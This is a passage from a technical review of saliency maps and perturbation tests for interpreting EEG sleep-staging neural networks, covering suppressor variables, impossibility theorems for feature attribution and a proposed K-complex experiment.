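Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that such cases call into question what it means for a model to use a feature. If the muscle activity itself changed, both channels would change together and the output would stay the same. The network can still be said to use the back channel, because editing one channel of a recording is different from changing the activity that produced it. A gradient for one channel describes only the effect of editing that channel, so a technician can't tell from it whether a tense neck will alter the label.

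*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes how a range of methods treat a suppressor in a simple linear model. The paper counts a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the class. By that standard, the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple model around a single input) all wrongly assign importance to the suppressor when the noise in the two channels is correlated. The paper's printed formula for integrated gradients contains squared inputs, which a linear model can't produce, but the correct formula leads to the same conclusion.

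Removing channel 2, the suppressor, makes the classifier less accurate, so tests that remove a feature and measure the loss of accuracy also rate it as important. This result correctly shows that the classifier uses the channel, although Wilming and colleagues regard it as a flaw in such tests.

For linear models, the 2013 paper proposes replacing each channel's weight with the covariance between that channel and the model's output. In the example with weights of 1 and 2, the channels have variances of 3.27 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The new value is 3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67 for channel 1 and −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0 for channel 2. These values correctly show that only channel 1 carries information about the class, but they would be a badly wrong guide to what the classifier uses, because channel 2 has the larger weight. Before choosing a method, an analyst has to decide whether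 to ask which channels carry information about the class or which ones the classifier uses.

#### Single-channel networks and Grad-CAM

Many sleep-staging networks receive only one EEG channel, but suppression can also work across time, with one part of the signal used to correct another. Haufe and colleagues' 2013 paper describes a classifier that subtracts brain activity before a stimulus from activity after it. The earlier period gets a large weight, although the stimulus can't have affected it. Some people have stronger 12–15 Hz activity in every sleep stage, so a sleep network could similarly compare a burst in this band with the background around it. The background would then affect the score without indicating N2.

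Neither Wilming and colleagues nor the two papers led by Haufe derive a formula for Grad-CAM. If a network has one feature map for each of two channels, averages each over time and subtracts one average from the other, Grad-CAM also subtracts one feature map from the other at each moment. The shared noise cancels, and only the signal remains on the saliency map. Suppression across time doesn't cancel this way. The background gets a negative value, which Grad-CAM sets to zero, so the saliency map doesn't show that the network made a comparison.

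#### How much suppressors matter in practice

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) confirmed in simulations that many methods assign importance to suppressors, but noted that the practical effect is hard to estimate. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, were more optimistic. They took recordings from 38 electrodes inside a patient's skull, added an artificial signal to some of them and trained linear classifiers to detect it. Electrodes without the signal ranked misleadingly high only when the signal was weak, and seldom reached the top ten.

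This result is partly due to the number of electrodes that carry the signal. If 30 of the 38 do, only eight can be false positives. The recordings also came from one person at rest, without the shared muscle noise that a scalp reference can introduce. The result is still somewhat reassuring about spindles, which usually stand out from the background and are associated with N2. It is less reassuring about N1, where the evidence is weak.

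Suppressors are probably a bigger problem when a highlight looks like a fault. In Jonas and colleagues' maps for critically ill patients, muscle activity usually counted as evidence against recovery, for no obvious medical reason. The network may have learned that fast brain activity is a good sign, and subtracted muscle activity because it looks similar. If so, removing muscle activity from the input, or penalising the network for using it, could make the predictions worse.

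### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what someone can learn about a model's behaviour from a map's values alone. Its main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and the model's average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input feature, the value for a feature depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

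A saliency map can satisfy completeness without giving any information about the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) points out that a map assigning the same value to every part of the input can satisfy several such requirements. For example, an N2 score of 3 spread evenly over 3,000 samples gives each sample 0.001, which adds up to the correct total.

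The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously within some range around its actual value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside that range.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any specified way within the range and are made of two straight pieces outside it.

Both assumptions are mild for a neural network. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the N2 score stays constant or rises when a spindle gets slightly larger. Under these assumptions, any rule based only on the map's values has success rates for the two kinds of model that, in the worst case, add up to no more than 1, a total the analyst could also reach by tossing a coin.

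The proof constructs models that behave differently near the actual input but get the same values. A simplified version has one input, the amplitude of a spindle, which is 20 microvolts in the real epoch and zero in the baseline. Each network's score changes in straight lines between the amplitudes shown:

| Network | Score at 0 | Score at 15 | Score at 20 | Score at 25 | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
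| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Networks A and B get the same value, although only B responds to a change of 5 microvolts. Neither A nor C responds to such a change, but they get different values.

The value of 2 correctly gives the drop in score from removing the spindle in networks A and B, because the baseline differs from the epoch only in the spindle. With the usual flat baseline, the rest of the signal disappears too, so the spindle's share need not equal the effect of removing it alone. With the earlier alternative, the same epoch with ordinary background in place of the spindle, all the map's values would fall within the spindle and add up to the effect of the replacement. But an analyst could get that total without a map by running the network on both versions and subtracting one score from the other.

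#### Whether the theorem covers Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM falls outside the theorem because it is neither complete nor linear. In the earlier example, its values added up to 2.5, but the score was 1.83. Its map was also blank when opposite weights cancelled, because the value at each position depended on the weights everywhere else. DeepLIFT is complete, but the theorem doesn't directly cover it either, because its values can depend on how a network is built as well as on what it computes.

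Falling outside the theorem doesn't make Grad-CAM more reliable. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained an image network with some weights fixed at zero so that it could not use the bottom 24% of a picture. The correct label was still among its top five predictions for 87.0% of images. They then tested it on 200 pictures with one animal in the part the network could use and another in the part it couldn't. Grad-CAM often highlighted both. Measured by the square root of summed squares, the map's size in the unused strip was about 0.22 of its total size, compared with 0.49 for a uniform map. A sleep-staging network with the same restriction could not use the last seven seconds of every epoch, but its Grad-CAM map could still highlight a spindle there.

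HiResCAM highlighted nothing in the strip hidden from the network, where the gradient is zero. But its maps were blank over 61% of the picture, including areas the network could use. Because receptive fields in the last layer are wide, a blank area on the stretched map doesn't prove that the network doesn't use that part of the picture.

#### Objections and narrower questions

The theorem concerns the worst case, and a trained sleep-staging network may be very different from the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this with an average-case result: for a family of simple curves with one random coefficient, any complete and linear method gets the direction of the model's response wrong at least a quarter of the time.

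They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether the map's values predicted the effect on the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient did better on some tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images. These experiments are less relevant to spindles than the theorem, which extends to groups of inputs. Each image test changed a single pixel, but a one-second spindle has 100 samples that change together, so the effect of changing just one isn't useful to know.

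Knowing more about the network can make a map informative. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if the set of models consistent with it is less complex than the set that was possible before. If we know only that a model is differentiable, its gradient at one point isn't informative, because the model could behave in any way a short distance away. The gradient becomes informative if we also know that the model's slopes and curvature are small.

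Suppose the N2 score rises by 0.2 for each microvolt of spindle amplitude, and this slope can change by at most 0.01 for each microvolt the amplitude changes. Shrinking the spindle by 5 microvolts then lowers the score by between 0.875 and 1.125. The range is 2 to 6 for 20 microvolts and 0 to 16 for 40 microvolts, at which point the gradient no longer shows whether the spindle matters at all. Sleep-staging papers don't normally report a limit on how quickly the slope can change. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could instead show that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

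Asking a narrower question also helps. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can always detect whether a model is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, they recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. They estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to detect more than 90% of the cases in which ten pixels affect a model's output, with no false alarms.

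Answering a question about one spindle can take far fewer runs of the network. If the score can change by at most 0.1 per microvolt, an analyst can test the spindle at 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 20 microvolts in 11 runs. Every amplitude in between is within 1 microvolt of a tested one, so the analyst knows the score to within 0.1 over the whole range. These runs show how the network responds to that spindle's amplitude in that epoch, which is more than a saliency map shows.

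### Location and property

Even a saliency map that perfectly locates the evidence doesn't show which property of the signal mattered. Haufe and colleagues (2024) similarly write that most methods are designed to identify the features a model uses, but not how or why it uses them.

Suppose an epoch contains a K-complex followed half a second later by a one-second spindle at 13 Hz and 20 microvolts, with no other activity between 8 and 16 Hz. Four invented networks compute the N2 score differently:

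- **Amplitude:** 0.15 times the peak amplitude at 12–15 Hz
- **Duration:** 3 times the number of seconds in which activity at 12–15 Hz exceeds 8 microvolts
- **Broad band:** 0.15 times the peak amplitude at 8–16 Hz
- **Combination:** 3 if a burst at 12–15 Hz above 8 microvolts starts within a second of a K-complex, and otherwise 0

All four give the epoch a score of 3, and all four scores fall to 0 without the spindle. A map of the effect of removing each waveform would therefore give the spindle the same value in every case. The differences appear only when the spindle or its surroundings change in specific ways:

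| Change | Amplitude | Duration | Broad band | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Half the amplitude | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Half the duration | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 Hz instead of 13 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| No K-complex | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A sleep technician would accept only some of these networks. The broad-band network would score a burst of alpha the same as a spindle. The amplitude network would count a burst that is too short to be a spindle. A lone spindle would not raise the combination network's score, although one spindle is enough to start N2 under the AASM rules. The combination network's map should highlight the K-complex as well as the spindle, but so would the map for a network that counts the two separately.

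A map over a spectrogram shows which frequencies matter to the network and when. The signed values of a plain gradient map may show whether the network responds to 13 Hz or 9 Hz, though most analysts discard the signs. Neither map shows whether a spindle has to last half a second for the network to respond to it.

### Evidence from absence

A heatmap works least well when a network recognises a stage by something that is missing. Suppose a network, like a scorer, recognises N1 by the disappearance of alpha, with an N1 score of 2 minus 0.1 times the average alpha amplitude over an epoch's 30 seconds. In an N1 epoch with only 2 microvolts of alpha throughout, the score is 1.8. In a Wake epoch with 20 microvolts, it is 0. Treating the amplitude in each second as the input gives these maps for the N1 epoch:

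| Method | Value for each second | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, flat baseline | −0.007 | −0.2 |
| Integrated gradients, Wake baseline | 0.06 | 1.8 |

Grad-CAM leaves the map blank because alpha counts only against N1. Integrated gradients with a flat baseline compares the epoch with a signal that has even less alpha, so the map shows a little evidence against N1. The main support for N1 is the constant 2, which doesn't belong to any part of the recording. The comparison with Wake does recover the reason for the high score, but it spreads the credit evenly across the epoch, so no single second stands out.

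If alpha continued for the first 12 seconds and then faded, the map with the Wake baseline would highlight the last 18 seconds. This would be faithful, but that stretch would probably contain some theta waves, and a reader looking for a waveform could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network had detected them.

Grad-CAM also tends to highlight large waves more than quiet stretches. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at a position is at least a fixed multiple of the size of the input beneath it. This holds even where the network can't use the input. They analysed images, but the same reasoning should apply to a one-dimensional signal. A K-complex would then tend to be bright whether or not the network used it, while a quiet stretch would be dim even if the network chose the label because that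 stretch was quiet.

The problem also affects N2. Scorers keep labeling epochs N2 partly because no arousal has occurred, and a network that learned this rule would have no waveform to highlight.

### Inferences that survive

Some conclusions do follow from a map, but they are narrower than the claim that a network recognises spindles:

| Map | What follows from it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
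| Plain gradient | How fast the score changes when a sample changes very slightly | The effect of removing a whole spindle |
| CAM, or HiResCAM with one fully connected final layer | How much each position in the last layer adds to the score | Which signal within the receptive field mattered, and why |
| Integrated gradients, flat baseline | How the score differs in total from that of a flat line | The effect of removing the spindle alone |
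| Integrated gradients, baseline that differs only in the spindle | The total effect of replacing the spindle with that background | Which property of the spindle mattered |
| Grad-CAM with other types of final layers | Nothing in general | Whether the network used the highlighted stretch |

The second row relies on the proof by Draelos and Carin.

Researchers often defend saliency maps as a source of hypotheses. Haufe and colleagues (2024) object that a method that can't distinguish suppressors from informative features is unreliable for scientific discovery. However, a hypothesis doesn't have to be reliable before anyone tests it. If researchers count a proposed marker in each sleep stage, as they could with the REM bursts in the study of children's sleep, they will find that a pure suppressor is equally common in all of them. The count takes time, but it keeps the map from leading them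 to a false conclusion.

The defence is also reasonable when maps are used to find faults, since a map can be a useful warning without being proof. Suppose 10 of 100 networks depend on an artefact, and the maps highlight it for 7 of those 10 and for 9 of the other 90. Of the 16 networks with a highlighted artefact, 7 (44%) would have the fault, compared with 10% of all the networks, so a highlighted artefact would be well worth investigating. But 3 of the 84 networks whose maps don't highlight the artefact would also depend on it, so a clean map would not rule out the fault.

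These percentages are invented, and success rates from photograph classifiers would be a poor substitute for measured ones. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, argues that whether an explanation is valid depends on the method, the model and the task together. To estimate the rates for sleep staging, researchers would have to train networks with and without known faults, then show their saliency maps to reviewers who didn't know which networks were faulty.

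## Removing, inserting and altering waveforms

An analyst can test directly whether a network uses a waveform by changing the waveform and checking whether the output changes. The analyst runs the network on an N2 epoch, replaces the spindle, runs the network again and compares the two N2 scores. If the score falls from 3.0 to 2.2, the spindle added 0.8 compared with whatever replaced it. This method needs no gradients or choice of layer, but a badly chosen replacement can change the score for reasons unrelated to spindles.

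Few if any published experiments seem to remove or insert individual spindles or K-complexes in the EEG given to a sleep-staging network. The closest experiments remove whole channels or frequency bands.

### Four ways to edit an epoch

The simplest edit, called occlusion, is to set a stretch of signal to zero. An analyst can slide a blank one-second window along the epoch in half-second steps and record the model's score at each position. This takes 59 runs and produces a heatmap of measured effects on that score.

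Filtering removes a range of frequencies, such as 11–16 Hz, and leaves the rest. The result can depend on whether the analyst filters the whole epoch or only the spindle. For example, the network invented earlier averages 30 capped amplitude readings and labels the epoch N2 only if the average is above 3 microvolts. Filtering only the second that contains the spindle lowers the average from 4.03 to 3.87, and the label stays N2. Filtering the whole epoch lowers the average to zero, so the label changes. An analyst who tried only the whole-epoch filter could wrongly conclude that the network depends on spindles.

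A third option is to replace the spindle with ordinary background from the same recording, preferably from a nearby epoch of the same stage, so that the edited epoch looks like normal sleep. Any one piece of background may be unusual, so it is safer to repeat the edit with perhaps 20 pieces and average the results.

To test insertion, the analyst adds a real spindle from the same sleeper, or an artificial one, to an epoch that has none. The analyst can vary an artificial spindle's amplitude, duration and frequency separately, which would distinguish between networks like the four hypothetical ones described earlier.

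### Removing whole channels

Alhazmi set each of SleepStageNet's five channels to zero in turn, using one of the ten trained models, and measured how far its agreement with the scorer fell:

| Channel set to zero | Fall in kappa |
|---|---|
| C4 (EEG) | 0.096 |
| First eye channel | 0.044 |
| C3 (EEG) | 0.034 |
| Second eye channel | 0.033 |
| Chin | 0.027 |

C3 and C4 sit on opposite sides of the head, and both record the central region where spindles are largest, so it would be surprising if C4 carried almost three times as much information about sleep. The network may have learned to rely on C4 during training, with C3 as a partial substitute. Alhazmi warns that the ranking could reflect such redundancy. Setting both EEG channels to zero at once would show how much the network depends on central EEG, but the published test removes only one channel at a time.

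Alhazmi also trained the same architecture from scratch on C4 alone. Average kappa was 0.600, compared with 0.634 for all five channels. Removing four channels before training lowered kappa about as much as removing C3 alone after training. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an average over ten models and the second comes from one. It still shows that a trained network can use channels that a network doesn't need in order to do well.

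Replacing a waveform with zeros is less of a problem for SleepStageNet than for most networks because its training data included similar gaps. Alhazmi blanked one randomly chosen channel in 15% of training sequences. In 30%, each epoch had a blank stretch of 0.39 to 1.56 seconds, about the length of a spindle. Training with random gaps probably also makes a network less dependent on any single short waveform, so a small effect from blanking one would not be surprising.

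In *Novel methods for elucidating modality importance in multimodal electrophysiology classifiers*, Ellis, Sendi and colleagues (2023) removed one type of signal at a time from the input to a convolutional network that stages single epochs. The network received one EEG, one eye and one chin channel. The data came from 22 people with insomnia, who each spent one night on a placebo and one on the sedative temazepam. Removing the EEG had the largest effect on correctly classified epochs in every stage except N1, where removing the eye channel had the largest effect. Slow eye movements are a sign of N1, which may explain the exception, but the network's F1 score for N1 was only 0.40.

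The effect of removal was also measured on individual epochs. In one person's recording, the eye channel mattered more than the EEG during the first 20 minutes of wakefulness, although the EEG mattered more for Wake on average. Maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) mostly agreed with the removal tests on correctly classified epochs but disagreed with them more often on misclassified ones.

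#### Zeros or electrical interference

Ellis and colleagues tried replacing each signal with zeros and with imitation interference from mains electricity, which a network should learn to ignore because it appears in many recordings. In several cases the imitation interference changed the classifications more than zeros did, which they present as an advantage. But a larger effect is not necessarily more accurate. If the network doesn't ignore the interference, part of the effect comes from adding it rather than from removing the signal.

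The imitation may also have differed from real interference. It combined random noise with a 50 Hz sine wave, but the recordings have 100 samples a second, exactly two per cycle of the wave. If those samples fall where the wave crosses zero, only the noise remains. Otherwise, the wave's samples alternate between one positive and one negative value.

The main measure was the percentage change in the number of epochs in each combination of true and predicted stage. This can mislead if a network defaults to one label when a signal is missing. Suppose a network correctly labels 70 of 100 N2 epochs with the EEG, but labels every epoch N2 without it. The number of correct N2 epochs rises by 43%, even though the network can no longer distinguish N2 from other stages. Comparing the scores for all five stages before and after the edit would reveal the problem.

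### Removing and adding frequency bands

Ellis, Lapera Sancho and colleagues removed frequency bands from 30-second segments of waking EEG in a later study of depression, *Identifying EEG Biomarkers of Depression with Novel Explainable Deep Learning Architectures* (2024). They converted each segment into its component frequencies with a Fourier transform, set the components in one band to zero and converted the rest back into a signal. They measured the change in accuracy for each of five bands, using 50 trained versions of each network.

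The same procedure would work for sleep staging, but those five bands would suit spindles poorly. Most of the spindle range falls in the 12–25 Hz band, which also contains much faster activity, and the rest falls in the 8–12 Hz band with alpha. Removing a band from the full 30 seconds would also remove the background activity in that band between spindles. A large effect would therefore show that the network uses activity in that band, but not that it uses spindles.

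*Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes the opposite experiment, in which researchers added activity in chosen frequency bands. They could identify the added band from the internal values of two models, REVE and LaBraM, at much lower levels of added activity than with the other models. They also altered recordings and measured how much the predicted probability of a seizure changed. These alterations affected LaBraM's predictions almost as much as noise did. A model can therefore register a frequency band accurately without its predictions depending on the medically relevant waveform. An experiment that inserts spindles should likewise include noise of equal strength for comparison.

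### Deletion tests for saliency maps

Researchers also use removal to evaluate saliency maps. In a deletion test, they remove the highest-ranked parts of the signal first and record how quickly the score falls. In an insertion test, they start with a neutral signal and restore the highest-ranked parts first. In both tests, a good map should change the score faster than a random ranking does.

Göktepe-Kavis and colleagues cite a study of real EEG in which some saliency methods did no better than random features in perturbation and deletion tests. This could mean that the maps were wrong, or that the deletions were so disruptive that the choice of samples hardly mattered.

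Deletions guided by a saliency map should be compared with deletions of random blocks of the same length, rather than of randomly chosen samples. If an analyst deletes a tenth of an epoch, or 300 samples, a smooth map might select three one-second blocks with six edges in total. Choosing individual samples at random would leave hundreds of isolated gaps, each adding a sharp spike. The random deletions could then do more damage than the map's, even if the map had found the right waveforms.

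Deletion tests can also remove frequency components. *Explain EEG-based End-to-end Deep Learning Models in the Frequency Domain* (2024) compares accuracy on the original data with accuracy after removing either the components that a method rates as important or the ones it rates as unimportant. Removing the important components should lower accuracy far more. The paper also notes that testing every component of every channel in every sample separately soon takes a lot of computation. For 1,000 epochs, five channels and 30 frequency components, it would take 150,000 runs. Testing the effect of one K-complex takes only a few runs per epoch.

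### When the edited signal is unlike anything in training

If an edited epoch is unlike those in the network's training data, it is out of distribution, and the network's response may have little to do with the missing waveform.

Cutting out a slow wave by setting the voltage to zero can accidentally add evidence for a spindle, even if the cut looks clean. Suppose a filter has 50 weights that follow a 12 Hz sine wave, with six full cycles in half a second. A constant voltage produces an output of zero because the positive and negative weights cancel. But if a steady 100 microvolts drops suddenly to zero partway along the filter, the weights no longer cancel, and the output can reach about 260. A 12 Hz oscillation with a peak of 10 microvolts produces 250.

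Fading the signal out over 0.2 seconds roughly halves the response in this example. A replacement that starts and ends at about the same voltage as the surrounding signal also helps. Using real background as the replacement avoids an unnatural flat stretch, although the network can still detect the joins.

A matched control, meaning an equally large change that leaves the waveform alone, helps to separate the effect of the waveform from the effect of editing the signal. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, show how much such a control can matter. They measured how units inside two EEG foundation models and an image model responded to edits in three datasets of waking EEG. Across 27 combinations of model, dataset and layer depth, removing 8–12 Hz activity changed these units 7.33 times as much, on average, as removing 30–34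 Hz activity.

However, EEG is much stronger at low frequencies, so removing 8–12 Hz had also changed the signal 3.4 to 8.3 times as much as the other edit, depending on the dataset. Cao and colleagues therefore weakened the larger edit in each recording segment until both edits had the same sum of squared changes. Much of the apparent preference for alpha then disappeared. The average ratio fell to 1.42 and was above 1 in 19 of the 27 combinations.

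Weakening the larger edit to match the smaller one left the typical alpha edit on one dataset at only 12% of its full strength, so the matched result mostly concerns slightly weaker alpha rather than missing alpha. The conclusion also depends on how edit size is defined. When Cao and colleagues instead divided the original responses by the spectral energy removed, the ratio was 0.28, which reverses the conclusion. They also used only one control band. Several controls with different content would better show whether a model responds to alpha in particular.

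### When another cue hides the effect

Removing a waveform may have little effect even if the network uses it, because other evidence in the input may be enough to keep the N2 score high. This is especially likely in networks that receive neighbouring epochs, since N2 epochs usually occur in long runs.

Suppose a network gives these N2 scores to an epoch with a K-complex:

| Neighbouring epochs | K-complex present | K-complex replaced | Effect of the K-complex |
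|---|---|---|---|
| Original N2 epochs | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| N1 epochs from the same sleeper | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

An analyst who edited only the K-complex would find an effect of 0.1 and might dismiss it. Editing the neighbouring epochs as well shows that the K-complex has a large effect when the neighbours don't already indicate N2. SleepStageNet receives ten epochs on either side of the one it labels, so even for the first N2 epoch of the night, the later epochs can indicate that N2 has begun. An analyst would have to replace those as well as the earlier ones.

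An analyst can also remove several waveforms together within one epoch. If the epoch contains five waveforms in total, counting both spindles and K-complexes, there are 32 combinations of present and absent, few enough to test them all. The analyst should record the classifier's scores as well as its label, because removing a waveform can change the scores a lot without changing the label.

Retraining after removal avoids unfamiliar inputs, because the new network learns from edited signals. But it shows whether a network can classify sleep stages without the waveform, not whether the original network used it. The new network can learn to rely on something else, as with SleepStageNet's missing channels. The edits can also reveal the sleep stage. If the researchers replace K-complexes throughout the training data, most of the edits will be in N2 epochs, and the network may learn that faint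 traces of editing indicate N2. Making similar edits in epochs of every stage would remove this clue.

With either remedy, an effect in a removal test still shows only that the network uses the signal. The signal itself may not indicate the sleep stage, as suppressor variables show.

### Representations inside the network

Researchers can also edit the network's internal values instead of the EEG. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) quotes a definition under which part of a model represents a concept only if it responds when the concept appears in the input and manipulating that part changes the concept's role in the prediction. Editing internal values tests the second condition.

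There is good evidence that some sleep models meet the first condition for spindles. Thapa, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2*, trained a foundation model on 235,865 overnight recordings without labels for stages or spindles. They then trained a simple linear classifier to detect spindles from the model's internal values for each second. The classifier's AUROC was at least 0.90, so a randomly chosen second with a spindle scored higher than one without at least 90% of the time.

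This shows that the spindle information is present, but not that the model's stage labels depend on it. SleepFM-2 chooses the stage with a separate network trained on the same internal values, and that network could work without using the spindle information. To test whether the labels depend on it, researchers would have to change that information and see whether the N2 score changes.

One approach finds a direction in the model's internal values that corresponds to a concept. Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model*, applied an early version, concept activation vectors, to a transformer named BENDR. Researchers usually train a linear classifier to separate examples with and without the concept, then calculate how fast the class score changes along the resulting direction. This comes closer to testing whether the model uses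 the concept than detecting the concept in its internal values does. But the result is a derivative, so like a plain gradient map it describes the effect of a very small change rather than the effect of removing a spindle.

Another approach is to erase a concept by removing all the information about it that a linear classifier could detect. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) mentions a study that does this with features such as the strength of frequency bands. For sleep staging, researchers could erase the spindle information and measure the N2 score again.

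Removing spindles without removing N2 as a whole is difficult. Thapa and colleagues calculate a direction for each concept by comparing average activity during the concept with average activity over a shared pool of recordings. Suppose a model has one internal value that is 1 during N2 and another that is 1 during spindles, and each is 0 otherwise. Both values are 1 during N2 spindles. If half of the pool is N2 and a tenth of the N2 seconds contain spindles, the pool averages are 0.5 and 0.05. The resulting direction is (0.5, 0.95), so moving against it weakens both the N2 background and the spindle, and a fall in the N2 score would not be surprising. Comparing spindle seconds only with other N2 seconds gives (0, 1), and moving against this direction does not change the background value.

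Thapa and colleagues measure how much the directions for different concepts overlap, which helps identify such problems. An experiment would also need a control, such as an equally large change in a random direction, and a check that the model still recognises Wake and REM. No one seems to have published such a test for spindles in a sleep-staging network.

### An experiment for K-complexes

Horie and colleagues found low heatmap values at K-complexes in Sleep-CAM, but these values don't show whether K-complexes lower the network's N2 score or have no effect on it. An experiment on N2 epochs with a K-complex and no spindle could settle this, for Sleep-CAM or any other network.

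#### Choosing the epochs

The epochs should come from people whose recordings were not used to train the network. The analyst should exclude spindles because they can occur together with K-complexes. *Spindle Power Is Not Affected after Spontaneous K-Complexes during Human NREM Sleep*, for example, shows a K-complex that ends in a spindle, and removing one would probably damage the other. The analyst should also exclude K-complexes with arousals, because these K-complexes don't mark the start of N2 under the AASM rules.

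About one in five N2 epochs would be suitable if the two waveforms occurred independently. This estimate, about 83 of 420 epochs, uses one expert's marks on Lajnef and colleagues' data.

*Expert Spindles in the Wild* would be a good source of epochs without spindles, because its annotators marked spindles across whole nights without seeing the sleep stages. K-complexes would need to be marked separately, and it would be best to use only those that two experts marked independently.

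#### Making the edits

The analyst makes four edits, each with faded edges:

1. Replace the K-complex in an N2 epoch with background from the same recording.
2. Leave the K-complex in place and add an equally large slow wave to a quiet part of the same epoch.
3. Insert a K-complex from the same sleeper into the first half of an N1 epoch.
4. Insert the slow wave from the second edit into the same N1 epoch instead.

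For the slow wave, software can subtract the replacement from the K-complex and scramble the timing of the component frequencies in the difference. This keeps the energy and the mix of frequencies but destroys the sharp negative wave followed by a positive one. An expert should check that the result doesn't look like another K-complex.

Replacing one piece of background with another would be too weak a control, because it changes the signal much less than replacing a K-complex does. If the squared voltage averages 1,600 µV² during the K-complex and 100 µV² in the background, replacing the K-complex with unrelated background produces a mean squared change of about 1,700 µV². Replacing background with unrelated background produces a change of only about 200 µV².

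Inserting a K-complex into N1 epochs tests whether it raises a network's score for N2. A K-complex at second 25 starts N2 only in the next epoch, so repeating the insertion there would show whether the network has learned this timing rule. Sleep-CAM can't learn the rule, so its scores should be about the same for both positions.

#### Interpreting the results

The simplest measure is N2's lead, the N2 score minus the N1 score. These are the main possible outcomes:

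| K-complex replaced (N2) | Slow wave added (N2) | K-complex inserted (N1) | Slow wave inserted (N1) | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead falls | Little change | Lead rises | Little change | The network uses K-complexes as evidence for N2 and distinguishes them from other slow waves |
| Lead falls | Lead rises | Lead rises | Lead rises as much | The network uses slow activity of any shape |
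| Lead falls | Lead falls as much | Little change | Little change | The network may be reacting to the edit itself, so the test is inconclusive |
| Little change | Little change | Lead rises | Little change | The network can use a K-complex, but these N2 epochs contain enough other evidence |
| Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change | There is no sign that the network uses K-complexes to separate N2 from N1 |

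The analyst should also compare the N2 and N3 scores. If replacing K-complexes raises the N2 score relative to N3, and inserting them lowers it, K-complexes shift the network's output toward N3. That would support Horie and colleagues' explanation that Sleep-CAM confuses K-complexes with delta waves. If the scrambled slow wave had the same effect, the confusion would extend to slow waves in general.

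If the network also receives neighbouring epochs, the analyst would repeat the edits using N1 epochs as the neighbours before accepting the last row of the table. As with Sandhu and colleagues' correlations, the confidence interval should be based on one average per sleeper, not individual epochs.

Researchers could then use the same epochs to test the saliency maps, by comparing each K-complex's value on the N2 map with the fall in the N2 score when background replaces it. A strong correlation across epochs would show that the map is a reasonable guide to how that network uses K-complexes, and researchers could then apply it to similar unedited recordings.
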